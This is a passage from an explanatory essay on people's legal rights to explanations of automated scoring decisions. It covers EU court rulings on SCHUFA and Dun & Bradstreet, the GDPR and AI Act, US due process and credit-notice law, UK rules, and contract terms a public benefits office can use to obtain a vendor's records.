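A company that sells scores can argue that these provisions do not apply to it, because its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked for the data SCHUFA held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights.

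In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's position and held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would have decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated it.

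MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the woman had not yet won, because the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal in her case, whether an exception allowed the scoring, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for that exception.

Under this ruling, an office that reviews its flags properly may have to explain less to claimants than one whose caseworkers approve every flag. If the invented office were in an EU country and its caseworkers cleared half of the flags, it could argue that the score did not determine the outcome and that Article 22 therefore did not apply. This fits Article 22's purpose of protecting people from unchecked automated decisions, but a claimant whose payments stop because a caseworker confirmed a mistaken flag needs an explanation just as much. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of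 automated decision-making, so the claimant could argue for it in other cases too. Neither this ruling nor the one that followed it settles the point.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a customer because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had scored her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. The customer, whom the court calls CK, complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the score. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that the information was protected as a trade secret.

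In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could understand the score from that. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already explained enough, even though it had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again.

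The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information the company had already given her suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month.

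In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a reference from the Vienna court, the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The company had to give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the calculation was. It also had to explain why the result it had described to CK differed from the one the operator apparently received.

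Giving CK a formula would not be enough. She could learn little from a list of 40 weights without also knowing which values the company had entered for her and what score she needed. A detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because few people could follow it. The judges suggested that the company might instead give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

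A short explanation is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder to check. An expert advising CK could recalculate her score from the formula and her values, whereas a single counterfactual would show only one way to change it. The CJEU did not adopt the list of other people's scores either. It pointed out that CK could separately obtain the data about her and check that they were correct. However, a company can still apply a different rule to correct data from the one it describes.

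The CJEU also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. The authority or court also may not withhold the whole explanation.

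More than five years after CK won her case, she still had no explanation. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out that the court interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The CJEU's interpretation binds other national courts facing the same issue, so later claimants should have less to argue about.

### Does the right reach the training data?

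If the claimant from the northern district could use this right, the office would have to reveal that the district was an input to the score. Would it also have to reveal that the northern branch had investigated five times as many claims?

The office probably would not have to reveal the investigation rates. The CJEU repeatedly tied the explanation to the use of the person's own data to obtain a result, but most of the training records concern other people, and the vendor used them before this claim existed. The explanation must also be concise. The claimant could still argue for disclosure, because the court referred to "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles and said that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people contest decisions, and the rates are this claimant's best ground for doing so.

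Discarded models are even harder to question under this right, because the vendor never applied them to the claimant and they are therefore hard to describe as part of the procedure "actually applied". A claimant could not use the right to find out whether an equally accurate model would also have singled them out. If the training data included the claimant's own past claims, they could ask for a copy of those records, including the labels, provided the vendor or the office could still identify which records were theirs.

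Data protection authorities can go further, because they can demand all the information they need for their work. If the claimant complained, an official could examine the investigation records even if the claimant never saw them. But the authority has to be willing to investigate. In the SCHUFA case, the authority had rejected the woman's complaint because nobody had established that the agency was breaking German law.

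Selbst and Barocas identified this limit in 2018, arguing that the GDPR and American credit laws deal almost entirely with models that people cannot understand, and do little for people who want to know whether a model's rules are justified. The 2025 ruling strengthened the right to a description of the rules, but the northern claimant could receive a clear description and still not know why the district counts.

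### Will the GDPR change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to Turki, on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page (2026), a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

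National governments seem less keen to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents them, appeared to drop the change. On 21 October 2026, the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes to the rules on AI training, sensitive data and cookies, but mentions none to Article 22.

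According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February. Negotiations then have to follow, and until they finish, Articles 15 and 22 continue to apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

### What the AI Act adds

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including scores that can deny people a loan and software that sorts job applications. The Act also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, so it would probably cover the invented office's score.

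| Article | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | The provider examines where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are meant to measure, and their likely biases and gaps | Regulators, through the documentation |
| 11, documentation | The provider records its main design choices, the reasons for them, the data and the tests before selling the system | Regulators |
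| 13, information for deployers | The provider explains the system's accuracy, its known limits and how to interpret its output | The deployer |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it | The people overseeing it |
| 26, duties of deployers | The deployer appoints competent overseers, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months and tells people that it is using the system on them | The affected person, who receives only the notice |
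| 86, explanation | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The affected person |

Article 10 comes closest to covering the questions a decision-maker should ask about data. A provider that considered what "overpayment recorded" was meant to measure, and how each branch chose the claims it investigated, would almost certainly notice the problem with the two districts. But while regulators can demand the technical documents that contain the answers, claimants cannot. Article 13 requires the provider to pass on relevant information about the training data only where appropriate, a condition the provider could interpret narrowly. The Act also does not expressly require the provider to list every model it tried, although a good account of its design choices would mention the main alternatives.

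Article 86 gives claimants a right to an explanation. It covers fully automated decisions and, unlike the GDPR, those in which a person used the system's output, so the office could not avoid it by showing that caseworkers review every flag. However, the office may need only a few sentences to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision: "The score flagged your claim. A caseworker then compared your rent with your tenancy agreement." The claimant would learn nothing from this about how the vendor built the score. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

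Articles 14 and 26 depend on people being able to oversee these systems effectively, so a regulator enforcing them will need to ask for evidence that people do so. Providers and deployers that break their main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

Most of this is not yet in force. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits score, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval later that month. According to Digital Policy Alert, the deal also set fixed dates for the Article 26 duty to notify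 affected people.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it protects only people affected by high-risk systems. A claimant who relied on it before December 2027 would probably have to argue about whether any system yet counted as high-risk.

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has delayed the rules without fixing this. An office that buys a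 score before December 2027 cannot count on the Act to obtain the vendor's records.

### Due process in American courts

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. But the Constitution prohibits public bodies from taking away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure, which can include a chance to challenge the evidence. Courts have disagreed about how much access to a score a fair procedure requires.

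In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected that he could not check how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him, because its developer treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered it enough that he could see his scores and check the answers and public records behind them. But it required the scores to come with a written warning to judges that the developer would not disclose the weights, that the scores were based on group data, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders. A judge who read the warning would know what to ask about COMPAS, but neither the judge nor the defendant could obtain the answers.

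Teachers in Houston had more success in challenging their ratings. Their school district based the ratings partly on how much pupils' test results had improved, and aimed to remove most teachers with low ratings. A software company calculated the ratings and kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district did not check the scores itself, and it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

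The judge wrote that when a public body makes such important decisions with an algorithm too secret to challenge, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not order the company to reveal its methods. His ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the district settled later that year, agreeing not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who had no way to test or challenge them independently. The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the rating system was irrational, so a public body may be allowed to use a poor score if people can check it. The decision came from a trial court and does not bind other courts.

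Lawsuits can give claimants access to the training data, because courts can order each side to hand over documents. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that the state used to set their care budgets. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented them, the case revealed that before fitting the formula, the state had thrown out about two thirds of its records because of errors. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state had violated the claimants' right to due process. No statute in the table would have given an individual claimant so much information about the fitting process, but getting it took years of work by lawyers and experts.

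### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, or tell them that they can ask for these, whatever kind of model the lender uses. Telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough. If a lender breaks these rules, applicants can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can correct any errors.

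These notices help people find wrong facts but are little help in judging the rules. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining whether the applicant had moved too recently. A rejected applicant would naturally assume that staying longer would help, but on an old scorecard that Selbst and Barocas describe, people who had just moved in scored higher than people who had lived at their address for a few years.

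### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require American federal courts to examine how a computer produced evidence. When an expert presents an analysis, the existing Rule 702 requires the side relying on it to show that it is probably based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid this test by submitting a computer's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same test to that output, unless it came from a simple scientific instrument.

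According to the draft note accompanying the rule, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. The opposing party could therefore ask about the data and the fitting process, and a court could exclude the evidence if the party offering it had no answers. One objection is that the rule might encourage parties to submit computer output without an expert whom the opposing party could question.

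The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The rule would not have helped Loomis, because it would apply only in federal courts, and even there the rules of evidence do not generally govern sentencing. It also would not apply to a hearing at a benefits agency.

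### Britain's current rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The changes took effect in February 2026 and allow organisations to make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, which many benefit claims contain.

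These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An office that gives caseworkers too little time for a proper review may find it hard to show that their involvement is meaningful. British claimants also keep the right to ask about the logic of automated decisions. The CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider them but need not follow them.

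A claimant who appeals to a benefits tribunal may not learn much about the score. The tribunal decides for itself whether the claimant is entitled to the money, usually on facts such as rent and income. It can restore the payments without finding out why the score flagged the claimant.

Freedom of information law is more promising because anyone can use it and it covers any records that a public body holds. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had used a request to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' own fairness analysis of its model for benefit advances. The analysis found statistically significant differences in outcomes, including by age, disability and nationality, but the department blacked out details such as which age groups were affected. Public bodies can withhold information if releasing it would harm a company's commercial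 interests or help people commit fraud, though they usually have to weigh this against the public interest. They also cannot release records that only the vendor has.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a man challenged the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider how their policies affect different groups, but the police had never checked whether the software worked less well on women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal called this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to the manufacturer. The ruling made the police responsible for finding out whether the software was biased, but it gave the public no right to see the training data.

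### The case for secrecy

Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. EU law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a vendor that publishes its methods permanently loses that protection. A competitor could then copy the vendor's one successful model without paying to develop the 200 that failed. If vendors expected this, fewer might invest in better models for public offices.

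Secrecy also makes cheating harder. If the office revealed that it never flags claims for less than £300, dishonest people could claim £299. Even the figure that would help the northern claimant could help dishonest claimants in the south, who would learn that their branch investigates only one claim in fifty. The office could reduce this risk by equalising the investigation rates before releasing the figures. The privacy of the other people in the training records is another good reason not to give those records to every claimant who asks.

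But these reasons justify controlling who receives the information, not withholding it from everyone. A judge or an auditor is unlikely to build a competing product or make a false claim. American courts can let experts examine code under orders that forbid them to share it, as a New Jersey court did in *State v. Pickett* (2021) for software that had analysed DNA evidence against a defendant. A vendor also has a weak case for keeping secret how its clients' investigators chose which claims to examine, because that choice is part of the clients' work, not the vendor's method.

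Courts have differed on who loses out from secrecy. In Wisconsin it was the defendant, because the court could use a score that he could not fully check. In Houston it was the public body, which could keep its vendor's secret but risked losing the use of the scores. The CJEU leaves an authority or a judge to decide in each case. Houston's approach suits a benefits office best, because the office chose the product and could have asked for answers before buying it, whereas the claimant had no say. However, the public could lose a useful tool, and the office might go back to a method that nobody had tested either. The CJEU's approach avoids this but can be very slow, as it was for CK.

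### What a buyer can secure by contract

An office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. At that point, it can ask for information that no claimant has a clear right to see, including the investigation records behind the labels and a list of the models the vendor tried. It should buy the score only if the vendor provides this information and the score passes a test on the office's own recent claims. If the data came from other agencies, the vendor may need their permission to share the records, which is much easier to arrange before the sale.

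The contract should let the office use the answers. A confidentiality clause that covers everything the vendor provides could stop the office from explaining a suspension to a claimant. The office needs permission to tell claimants which facts the score uses and how often its flags are wrong, and to give the rest to courts, tribunals, regulators and auditors in confidence. The contract should also require the vendor to help quickly with claimants' requests, because EU and UK data protection law normally gives the office a month to reply.

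Other terms should protect the office after launch. The vendor should announce every update in advance and keep the old version running while the office tests the new one. The vendor should also keep its development records for as long as claimants can challenge decisions based on the score, and deposit a copy with a third party in case the vendor goes out of business.

Public buyers can use existing templates for some of these terms. Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms that separate three kinds of information: how the vendor built the system and what choices it made, the technical details an auditor would need, and explanations for affected people. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission later developed model clauses for AI purchases across the EU. A large vendor may still refuse to change its usual contract for a small office, which would have more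 influence if it bought jointly with other offices.

A vendor's promise to answer questions is worth little without a penalty for breaking it. The contract should let the office withhold payment until the records arrive, and end the contract if they do not. This is simpler than suing for damages, because the office would struggle to prove how much money it had lost by not receiving a list of discarded models. Claimants usually cannot enforce these terms because they are not parties to the contract, so they depend on the office to do it. The office should also be able to stop using the score at any time without paying for the remaining years. Otherwise, its managers will have a financial reason to keep using a score they can no longer justify.
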